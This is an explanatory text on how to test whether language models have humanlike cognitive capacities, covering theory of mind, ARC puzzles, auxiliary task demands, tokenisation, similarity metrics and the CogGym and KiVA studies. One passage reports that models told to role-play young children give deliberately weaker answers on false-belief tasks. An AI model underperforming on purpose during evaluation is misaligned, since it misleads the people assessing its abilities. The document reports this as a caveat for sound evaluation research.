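Models can also use *accidental cues*, or shortcuts, which are features of the test items that happen to go with the right answer. These are the nearest equivalent to the questioner's stoop, which Voudouris and colleagues compare to the textures and patterns that some image-recognition networks rely on. Experimenters can break the link between the cue and the answer, and a model that still answers correctly must be using something other than that cue. They can also remove the information needed to solve the problem and leave the rest, and a model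 that still answers correctly must then be using something other than that information.

Each of these explanations can account for part of a score. If a score drops from 90% to 70% on altered items, at least some of the original successes depended on something the experimenter had considered irrelevant, but the drop does not show that all of them did.

### The dispute over theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to someone. Psychologists often test children for it with a false-belief task. In one version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. A child passes the test by saying that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he still believes the chocolate is there.

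False-belief stories are common in psychology books, so a model could have learnt the usual answers. Kosinski (2024) tried to prevent this by having a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. This is good evidence that the model was not repeating memorised answers to those particular stories, but it could still have relied on approximate retrieval, adapting answers from similar stories in its training data.

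Ullman (2023) tested that possibility by making small changes to the tasks that reverse the correct answer. In a classic task, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. A subject that works out what the person can see should now answer "popcorn", while one that follows the usual pattern should still answer "chocolate". GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but failed many of the altered ones.

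One objection is that GPT-3.5, which learned about the world only through text, might have been able to reason about beliefs but not to infer that people can see through a clear plastic bag. An experimenter could check this by first asking the model whether the person can see the popcorn. If it answers yes but still predicts that the person believes the bag contains chocolate, a failure to make that inference does not explain the error. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because Kosinski's best result came from GPT-4 and these failures came from GPT-3.5, an older model.

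*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared three models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Llama 2 beat people only on the faux pas test, in which a speaker hurts someone without knowing a relevant fact. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know the fact, Llama 2's advantage turned out to be illusory. It may have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know the fact, whatever the story said.

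*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) examined newer models that developers train to work through a problem before answering, by rewarding answers that a program can check. These reasoning models were consistently less sensitive to changes in the wording and the stories. De Haan and colleagues attribute this more to greater reliability in finding the correct solution than to a fundamentally new form of reasoning about minds. Even on this interpretation, the result weakens Ullman's objection for these models, because his evidence was that small changes caused a model to answer incorrectly.

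Researchers can also look inside a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models and trained simple classifiers on their internal activity. The classifiers could separately identify what the character believed and what was true. If a model had stored only the true location of Maxi's chocolate, no classifier could have recovered his false belief from its activity. In general, though, a classifier can find information that a model does not use when it answers.

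A model may also describe someone's belief correctly and then fail to act on that description. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced stories with games. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a computer opponent chooses whether to inspect. The opponent adapts to what the player seems to expect, so a good player has to consider how its choices will affect the opponent's next move.

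Sohail and colleagues then compared several explanations of the choices:

- the player repeats whatever has paid off, without considering the opponent
- the player predicts the opponent from its past moves
- the player also allows for its own influence on the opponent

The explanation that included the player's own influence was the best fit for both people and GPT-5. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people. GPT-4.1 earned much less, and among the explanations that involved learning, the one based on past payoffs fitted it best.

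In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the researchers replaced the three words with the letters J, Q and Z because models have known biases in the ordinary game. GPT-5 scored higher than people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

Unlike a total score, this method tests rival explanations directly against the choices, but it can only pick the best explanation on the list. In the employee game, the explanation that best fitted GPT-5's choices implied that GPT-5 would switch between working and shirking on about 43% of rounds, but it switched on 53%. The results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are harder to accept because, when the researchers prompted it to predict the opponent's move first, the most sophisticated explanation fitted its choices best even though that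 explanation's predictions were worse than chance. The games make it likely that GPT-5 can use its opponent's behaviour to guide its own, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by the same process as people.

### Comparing the rule with the answer

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles around ideas that he considers close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. In 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a set of these puzzles at its high-effort setting.

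*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models reach such scores by using the ideas Chollet had in mind. The researchers, who include Mitchell, used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 items built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They gave the items to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with digits standing for colours. Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared these answers with grids and rules from an earlier study, in which people had solved the same items as pictures.

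They then sorted the rules by hand into those that were intended, those that were unintended but still fitted the examples, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid for the new case. In another puzzle, which showed overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom one as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule gave the correct grid without using the concept of one thing lying under another.

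These are the results when the models had moderate time to reason and could run computer code:

| Subject | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Stated rule matched the grid produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 92.4% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | not reported |

According to Mitchell's summary, models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, and people for about 90%. The human figure leaves out 19% of the rules that accompanied correct grids, because the researchers could not classify them. If all of those were unintended or wrong, people would have stated the intended rule only 74% of the time, about as often as the models. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

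A stated rule is useful evidence only if it relates to how the model solved the puzzle, and a model could produce a rule to fit an answer it had reached in some other way. Beger and colleagues therefore compared each rule with the grid the model had produced, whether the grid was right or wrong. The two matched in over 90% of cases. The wrong grids are the most informative because many different rules lead to the correct grid. If a faulty rule leads to exactly the faulty grid the model produced, the rule probably reflects how the model reached it. The match is not proof, because the model wrote the rule and the grid in a single reply and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

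A rule may also describe only one attempt. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the items, and the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall percentages were stable across runs, so they are more reliable than any single example.

A stronger doubt arises because Gemini saw digits, which let it sort colours by number, while people saw only colours. People given digits might have used some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the assumption that a high score on ARC shows humanlike abstraction. The digits do not affect that reply, since the models that scored highly on ARC also saw digits.

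The unintended rules also illustrate a problem with Morgan's canon, which is that the choice of the simpler explanation can depend on whether one counts steps or concepts. For a puzzle that required picking out a repeating pattern, o3 gave a five-step procedure for deleting background cells and finding the shortest repeat in each row and column. This procedure is much longer than "copy the pattern once", but it requires only counting and comparison, not the concept of an object.

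### Newer models and higher scores

All three of these models date from 2025. In a preliminary test of the later GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every intended rule unchanged. On the original ARC (ARC-AGI-1), the model's accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. Part of the score therefore depended on the digits, but the model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the drop may have occurred because grids are less often written in symbols.

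*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that anyone can download on 1,600 new puzzles built around the same 16 concepts. The models averaged 54% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. The gap could be due to contamination, meaning that the models saw the original puzzles in training, but it could also arise because the new puzzles are harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver must show the count as coloured stripes laid over the grid, a format that may be less familiar to the models.

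Each new puzzle had ten test grids, so a rule that worked by luck on one would often fail on another. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. A test with a single grid per puzzle would have hidden this inconsistency.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced more similar activity than puzzles that required different ones. This held in up to 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, and in 72% after the researchers matched the puzzles for appearance. Grouping the puzzles by the designers' concepts gave a weaker pattern, at 65%. The model thus seems to form abstractions, though they differ from the designers' concepts. The researchers have not yet shown that the model uses these abstractions to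 solve the puzzles, which would require altering the activity and checking how the answers change.

The latest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, has a different format, a set of new interactive environments to which an AI agent must adapt as it goes (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The same model reached 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's system (EconoTimes, 2026). *AI #197*, by thezvi, names a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest.

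A difference in the model's training cannot explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from letting the model keep its previous reasoning and compress its record of the game. Better memory may reveal a capacity that poor memory had hidden, but the higher score does not show what that capacity is.

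A score of 99.9% on unfamiliar games makes a narrow shortcut unlikely, because the shortcut would have to work in nearly all of them. But the score doesn't show whether the models used the intended concept or another rule that works equally well in every game the designers built. To find out, researchers would have to collect the models' rules, as Beger and colleagues did, or build new games in which the two rules lead to different moves.

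## Finding out whether a failure hides an ability

Tests can also underrate a subject. Nearly every test requires something besides the capacity under study, such as memory, eyesight or the ability to follow instructions, and a subject that lacks it will fail even if it has the capacity. Psychologists call this an *auxiliary demand*. To find out whether one caused a failure, an experimenter lists everything the test requires, removes or reduces one demand at a time, and sees whether the subject now succeeds. An experimenter who changes two demands at once cannot tell from a success which one caused the failure.

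An easier version of a task, like any allowance for a subject's limits, must still test the capacity. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe the aim as a purer test, not necessarily a more lenient one. In their arithmetic example, smaller numbers make the arithmetic itself easier, so a child who passes only with those has shown the limits of her arithmetic. Replacing a word problem with a plain sum removes the reading but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so a child who passes only then probably had trouble with the reading.

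### Object permanence in infants

*Object permanence* is the knowledge that things still exist when they are out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants younger than about nine months did not search for toys he had hidden, for instance under a cloth. He concluded that they lacked object permanence. Many later psychologists disagree, and *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives two of their explanations. Infants may forget the toy, or they may be unable to coordinate the actions needed to get it.

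Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman designed a test that required no searching. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), they showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. They then placed a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the two would have touched. In the other, the screen swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second, impossible event, and the researchers concluded that the infants knew the box was still there.

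Critics reply that longer looking shows only that infants can tell the two events apart. The infants may have preferred the full swing because it involves more movement or because they had already been watching it and it was familiar. In either case, they should also look longer at it when nothing is in the way. Baillargeon and colleagues tested this by placing the box beside the screen, and the infants did not look longer at the full swing. In 1999, however, Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer reported that infants of about the same age looked longer at the full swing without a box in its path. Because these results conflict, the drawbridge experiment alone is weak evidence that five-month-olds have object permanence.

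Searching may also require a stronger memory than looking does. An infant with only a faint memory of the box might notice that something is wrong but be unable to reach for it. Yuko Munakata and colleagues (1997) tested whether infants fail to search because they struggle with the actions involved. They taught seven-month-olds how to retrieve a toy and then placed either a transparent or an opaque screen in front of it. The infants retrieved the toy more often when they could see it, although the actions were the same, so clumsiness cannot fully explain why they fail to search.

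That leaves memory, which is harder to classify because its role depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that infants know hidden things exist, a poor memory for where the toy went is an auxiliary demand. But if it is that infants can keep track of hidden things, memory is part of the capacity, and a test that needs no memory would not measure it. The experimenter has to decide whether memory is part of the capacity when stating the claim.

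### Dogs and the moving container

Psychologists have tested dogs with a harder version of Piaget's task. The experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do not reliably look behind the screen, and early researchers concluded that they cannot track hidden objects. According to Voudouris and colleagues, later research found that the container distracts dogs, which follow it instead of the reward. Corsin Müller and colleagues reported in 2014 that such a container also made dogs do worse at visible displacement tasks. Dogs can see the object move to its hiding place in these tasks, so an inability to track hidden movement would not explain the worse performance.

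Voudouris and colleagues add that several independent measures now suggest that dogs have object permanence, which is good evidence that a dog knows a hidden reward still exists. But if the dog watches the reward being hidden, the test does not show whether the dog can work out that a reward has moved while out of sight. To test that, an experimenter would need to keep the movement hidden and remove the distraction of the container.

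### Long sums in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Voudouris and colleagues compare the dogs' difficulty with the trouble language models have had with large numbers. Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into *tokens*, chunks that the model handles as single units. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this software cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. People start from the right, which keeps the thousands in one number lined up with the thousands in another.

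Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, added commas to the numbers, which forced the software to group the digits from the right. They gave each model 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, along with eight worked examples. The table shows how the software divided one sum, and the accuracy of the March 2023 models on all 90:

| Format | Tokens in 8302080 + 3529456 | Tokens in the answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
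|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 | 75.6% | 84.4% |
| With commas (not shown) | 8, 302, 080 and 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 | 97.8% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hashes as with commas, so the commas probably didn't help just because people often write long numbers with them and the format was familiar from training. Commas also add tokens, and a model performs some computation for each one, so the extra computation might have helped. To test this, Singh and Strouse added separators that kept the digits grouped from the left, and in another test they added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change raised accuracy to the level reached with commas.

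The version with commas still tests addition, because the commas reveal none of the answer and the model has to make every carry. GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when it received the sum without commas and rewrote it with them before answering. So it could remove the obstacle itself, although it needed worked examples to prompt it.

These results are more than three years old. Later in 2023, an updated GPT-4 narrowed the gap between the two formats, but GPT-4 Turbo widened it again. Other models of that time, such as Llama and PaLM, used a separate token for each digit, which avoids the misalignment. If a current model adds badly, tokenisation may have nothing to do with it. Testing the same sums with and without commas would be an easy way to check.

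### Grammar, probabilities and direct questions

An experimenter can ask a language model which of two sentences is better, or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model that has learnt the rule should give the correct sentence a higher probability. Asking directly adds an auxiliary demand, because the model must also understand the question and report a judgement. Hu and Levy found that comparing probabilities generally gave results at least as good as asking.

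Hu and Frank tested whether auxiliary demands affect weaker models more, as they seem to affect younger children more. They used 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On grammar, the models generally did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences than when they asked the models directly, and this gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The trend was the same for predicting a missing word. On digit puzzles, having to produce an answer instead of choosing one lowered the smaller models' scores more.

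The pattern did not hold in every case. In two families of models, the gap on grammar stayed about the same at every size, and the trend was not statistically significant for trick questions that invite a wrong first answer. The models had also received no further training after learning to predict text, so a direct question was particularly demanding for them. The gap may be smaller in models that developers have trained as assistants.

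These methods can change the outcome of a dispute. Dentella and colleagues had asked several models whether 80 sentences were grammatical, and concluded that the models could not tell and were biased towards "yes". In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues responded by pairing each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature and comparing the probabilities the models gave the two. The models scored at or near the maximum on everything except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The rat the cat chased ran". People also do badly on those sentences, judging only 47.1% correctly.

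Hu and colleagues also found that the models had given open-ended answers, while the people had pressed one of two keys. When four models received the same prompt as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people by Dentella's own marking.

### Larger models often do better when asked

In more recent studies, larger models have often done better when asked directly. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on grammar when tested by comparing probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. An experimenter who used only probabilities could now underrate a large model.

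These methods may not measure the same knowledge. Song and colleagues found that the two methods' results agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. A small model whose probabilities favour the correct sentence has learnt something about grammar, but it may be unable to use that knowledge to answer a question, so anyone relying on it to correct essays needs to know how it answers.

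Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that some models with far fewer than 70 billion parameters did much better when asked directly than when he compared the probabilities they gave to sentences. He tested whether 17 models understood emphasis. For example, if Phil gave a book to a senator and someone asks who got it, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Small models did better when he compared probabilities, but the best result, 95.3%, came from asking Google's Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences. When he removed the context, the larger models scored only slightly above chance, so their success depended mostly on understanding what the emphasis was for.

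### Two anthropocentric biases

*Anthropocentric bias* is treating the human way of doing something as the only genuine way. Millière and Rathkopf identify one form of it, *auxiliary oversight*, as the assumption that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the capacity. They point out that researchers readily question whether a model's success is genuine but seldom question its failures.

Besides auxiliary demands, they discuss two other causes of misleading failures. The first is that a model may not have enough computation to reach the answer. One experimental model can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In a test question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars, and the model had to say whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It favoured "jars" after only a few rounds of refinement, and the correct answer, "glow sticks",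 after more. The second cause is that one process inside a model may interfere with another. In research on small networks learning a form of addition, the networks had developed a general method, but memorised answers still caused errors until further training removed those answers.

The other bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a model's successful method because people do not use it. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is. A system with a general procedure for addition is competent at it, even if no person adds that way. Looking up memorised sums does not count as competence, because it fails on new sums.

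One might reply that an unfamiliar method can fail on problems we wouldn't expect, and GPT-3.5's results on sums written without commas support this. Singh and Strouse gave it 1,300 further sums. In 400 of them the answer was longer than both numbers being added. GPT-3.5 solved 8.25% of these, and nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. It missed only 56 of the other 900. More carries make addition harder for people but made little difference to GPT-3.5, so a tester who varied only the carries would have missed the problem.

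The reply does not justify dismissing a method just because it is not human. People's methods have weak points too, as their scores on centre embedding show. Lampinen found that language models given a few examples handled nested sentences as well as people or better, including sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. But the reply is right that testing a model only on items that are hard for people is not enough. Testers also have to look for items that are hard for the model's method, much as new grids exposed some of the unintended rules in ConceptARC. If the method works on those too, the only remaining objection is that it is not human.

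### When an excuse should count

Anyone determined to show that a model has a capacity can always find another excuse for its failure, such as an unclear prompt, text split into awkward tokens, too little time, or interference from some other process. If we accept every excuse, no result can show that the model lacks the capacity.

An excuse for a failure should count only if it predicts a new success. Whoever offers it should name the demand that caused the failure and say in advance under what conditions the subject will succeed once that demand is removed. If the subject still fails under those conditions, the failure counts against the claim that it has the ability. For example, "the model needed more time" predicts that accuracy will rise as the model gets more computation, so the excuse fails if accuracy doesn't rise. Interference is the easiest excuse to abuse, because it can explain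 almost any error. To test it, researchers have to identify the interfering process, disable it and see whether the errors disappear.

Pasternak's study is a good example of such a test. He suspected that the probability method underestimated the larger models because models rarely produce bold type or capitals unprompted, which makes both sentences in a pair improbable. This should matter less when the model only reads the sentences. He therefore predicted that stranger markings would reduce accuracy more under the probability method than under direct choice. When he replaced the usual markings with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", accuracy generally fell under both methods, but more under the probability method. Direct choice was significantly more accurate in five combinations of model and prompt with the usual markings, and in twelve with random symbols.

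The dispute over Lewis and Mitchell's altered alphabets shows why the easier version also needs checking. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who ran the original study of GPT-3, replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. If so, a model with such a tool should succeed, and Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did solve such puzzles when it could write and run code. That satisfies the rule, provided the code only counted positions. If the code also worked out the analogy, the success would not show that counting caused the earlier failures. A cleaner test would give the model each letter's position but no code.

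Sometimes an experimenter cannot remove a demand that may be causing the failure, as when an animal will work only for food but the food distracts it. The failure is then weak evidence that the animal lacks the capacity, but the possible distraction is not evidence that the animal has it, so the experimenter should leave the question open.

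## Scoring how alike the answers are

Even after a fair test, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a similar result. A child and a model may get the same number of answers right but fail on different questions. Two people may rank crimes in the same order but disagree about how bad each one is. Every similarity score picks up some of these differences and misses others, so whether a model looks humanlike depends partly on the choice of score.

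### What each score can show

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a subject gets right. It is easy to understand, but it needs questions with right answers, and two subjects with equal accuracy may have little else in common. Suppose a child and a model each get 75% of the questions right. Even if their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both wrong on 62.5% of the questions (0.75 × 0.75 plus 0.25 × 0.25). Only agreement above that level suggests the same questions are hard for both. Where both fail, the experimenter can also check whether they chose the same wrong answer.

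Questions about blame often have no agreed right answer, so researchers compare average ratings. In this invented example, people and three models rate how much blame four acts deserve, from 0 to 100:

| Act | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm, by accident | 20 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Small harm, on purpose | 40 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Great harm, by accident | 60 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
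| Great harm, on purpose | 80 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| **Squared correlation with people** | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Average difference from people** | | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between two sets of ratings, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. *Squared correlation*, or R², is the share of the variation in people's average ratings that the line accounts for. Model A gets a perfect score because its ratings rise by 10 points whenever people's rise by 20. Its ratings still differ from people's by 10 points on average, and its blame rating for the mildest act is twice theirs. These differences hardly matter to a researcher who wants to know which acts people consider worse, but they would matter to anyone using the ratings to set fines.

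Model C ranks the acts in exactly the opposite order to people and also gets a perfect score, because squaring removes the minus sign, so readers should check that the unsquared correlation is positive.

Model B has a different fault. Its score of 0.80 is high, but its ratings don't depend on whether the harm was deliberate, so it fails completely if the experiment was meant to test whether intention affects blame. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit the data well overall and still miss the contrast that motivated the experiment. Reporting the contrast itself reveals the problem. When the harm is deliberate, people's ratings rise by 20 points, model A's by 10 and model B's not at all.

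Averages also hide disagreement among people. If half of them rate an act at 0 and the other half at 100, their average is 50, and a model that always answers 50 matches it even though no person gave that answer. *Distributional divergence* measures how far apart two sets of answers are, from 0 when the proportions are identical to a maximum of 1. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the answers would have to shift to turn one set into the other. Here every answer has to shift by 50 points on a 100-point scale, so the divergence is 0.5.

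A score means little unless we know how closely people's answers match each other. Researchers measure this with *split-half reliability*. They divide the participants into two halves at random, correlate the halves' average answers, and repeat this many times. Half a group gives less stable averages than the whole group, so they raise the resulting correlation, *r*, with a standard formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). If the halves correlate at 0.80, the corrected figure is 0.89, and its square is 0.79. A model with a squared correlation of 0.75 would then be doing nearly as well as the data allow.

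The score also depends on which model output researchers compare with which human measure. Shah and colleagues call this choice the *linking hypothesis*. For example, researchers may assume that people read a word more slowly when the model gives it a lower probability. A close match under one linking hypothesis may weaken or disappear under another.

### CogGym

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these measures on an unusually large scale. The researchers gave 258 experiments from 100 published papers to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. More than 30 laboratories contributed experiments, on topics such as causes, other people's beliefs, moral judgement, physical events and the use of language. An AI agent converted each experiment into a standard file format, and a researcher checked the result against the original. The same file generated both the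 web page for human participants and the prompt for the models. The models answered each item ten times.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Squared correlation with people (higher is closer)** | | | |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reference (split-half) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Distributional divergence from people (lower is closer)** | | | |
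| Best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Human reference (split-half) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random answers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest squared correlation in all three columns. On text and images, the best models score well above chance but well below the human reference. On video, the best divergence is only slightly better than that of random answers.

The video correlation is also hard to interpret. The human references come only from experiments with enough individual answers on record. When Wu and colleagues limited the models' scores to these experiments, the best results were 0.60 on text (Grok 4.3), 0.53 on images and 0.23 on video (both Gemini). Gemini's average on all 85 video experiments was 0.43. If it averaged 0.23 on these 62, it must have averaged about 0.97 on the other 23, which is higher than the human reference. Missing results might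 explain the discrepancy, but 0.23 is the safer figure to compare with people.

Larger models matched people better. Among models whose size is public, the correlation between size and fit was 0.81 on text. Once the researchers allowed for size, newer models were slightly better on video but no better on text or images. Fit has improved much more slowly than performance in mathematics and coding, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a program can check answers in those subjects during training. The advantage of size may also depend on the measure, since Shah and colleagues note that larger models do not necessarily predict people's reading times better.

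Training on human answers did not guarantee a closer match. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 0.42 on text, slightly lower than the ordinary assistant version, which scored 0.48.

The divergence scores need more caution than the correlations. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers vary less than people's do. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 38% and Claude Opus 10%. Wu and colleagues therefore asked each model to predict how a group of people would answer, and used the predictions to calculate divergence. This tests how well a model predicts people's answers, not whether its own answers match theirs. When the researchers used Gemini's own repeated answers instead, its median divergence on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29.

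A low score can come from a reasonable difference in judgement or from a plain mistake, and averages don't show which. In one experiment, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of 11 people thought so, but Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, because all the numbers were odd. In another, people had to say which of two objects lay under a cloth, and 97% of the 29 people correctly chose a bicycle, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 always chose a table. These items are not typical, because Wu and colleagues picked them for their severe disagreement.

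### Other explanations of the gap

The gap between models and people might be due to noisy human data or to errors in converting the experiments. Wu and colleagues tested this by rerunning 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new people. The mean squared correlation with the original human averages was 0.84 for the new participants and 0.62 for Gemini, so these problems cannot explain the whole gap. But the gap is smaller here than in the main results, and comparing new participants with the original ones sets a more realistic standard than comparing two halves of the same group. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did. In another, a video experiment, the squared correlation was 0.21 for Gemini and 0.92 for the new participants.

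Contamination, by contrast, would make the models look more like people than they are. To test for this, Wu and colleagues removed the identifying details from 175 experiments and asked models to name the source. Gemini gave the exact title for 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. The models did not match people significantly better on the experiments they recognised more closely. This is reassuring, but a model may have learnt something from a paper without being able to recall its title.

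Wu and colleagues dispute the common objection that models differ from people because they are better. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had published accuracy figures, and in those people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also resembled people more in the experiments where it did better relative to them, whereas the objection predicts that it would resemble them less. Many of the remaining experiments involve judgements, such as how much blame someone deserves, that have no answer key, so "better" has no clear meaning.

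The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. Eleven experiments are too few to rule out the objection, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that people and Gemini were equally accurate. But someone who explains a different judgement about blame as a better one would have to say what makes it better.

These results also do not cover the latest systems, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which their developers released or announced in September 2026. The newest models in CogGym include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

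### Why a model has no mental age

A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score. The measure is useful, within limits, because children's abilities tend to develop together. A child who scores like a six-year-old on one test will probably do roughly what six-year-olds do on others, so a teacher can use the score to guess what the child is ready to learn. GPT-4 got the same total as six-year-olds on Kosinski's false-belief tasks, but giving it a mental age of six would assume that its abilities are related in the way children's are.

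This inference depends on a regularity in human development, and a model did not develop in that way. It may write a competent essay on tax law and fail a puzzle that a four-year-old finds easy. Its total on one test therefore predicts its total on the next poorly, and the label "six" adds no information to the total. A child and a model can also get the same total in different ways. The child may miss a third of the questions because her attention wanders, while the model misses every question of one kind and no others.

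A model's apparent age can depend on the prompt. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six and gave them false-belief tasks. Across 1,296 simulated children, the answers were correct more often, and the language was more complex, as the simulated age rose. A low score may therefore reflect the character the model is playing, which is another reason to report the prompt.

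It is more informative to give children and models the same task and compare their results one part at a time.

### Visual analogies

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures of toys and household objects. A subject sees an object change in colour, size, number, rotation or reflection, and has to say which kind of change it was. A subject who gets this right then says exactly how the object changed, for instance that it turned through 90 degrees or became two objects. Finally, every subject sees a new object and chooses the picture that shows it after the same change.

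The participants were 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five, with an average age of just over four. Each child answered ten items from a set of 1,400. The researchers also tested four models that can process images: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V, and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. The children heard simpler wording than the adults, but this wording did not improve the models' results.

Three of the models beat the children at naming changes of colour and rotation. The models did worse when they had to specify the change, and worse still when they had to apply it to a new object. On number and reflection, even o1, the best of them, did worse than the children at applying the change. Any mental age assigned to o1 would therefore be higher or lower than the children's depending on the question.

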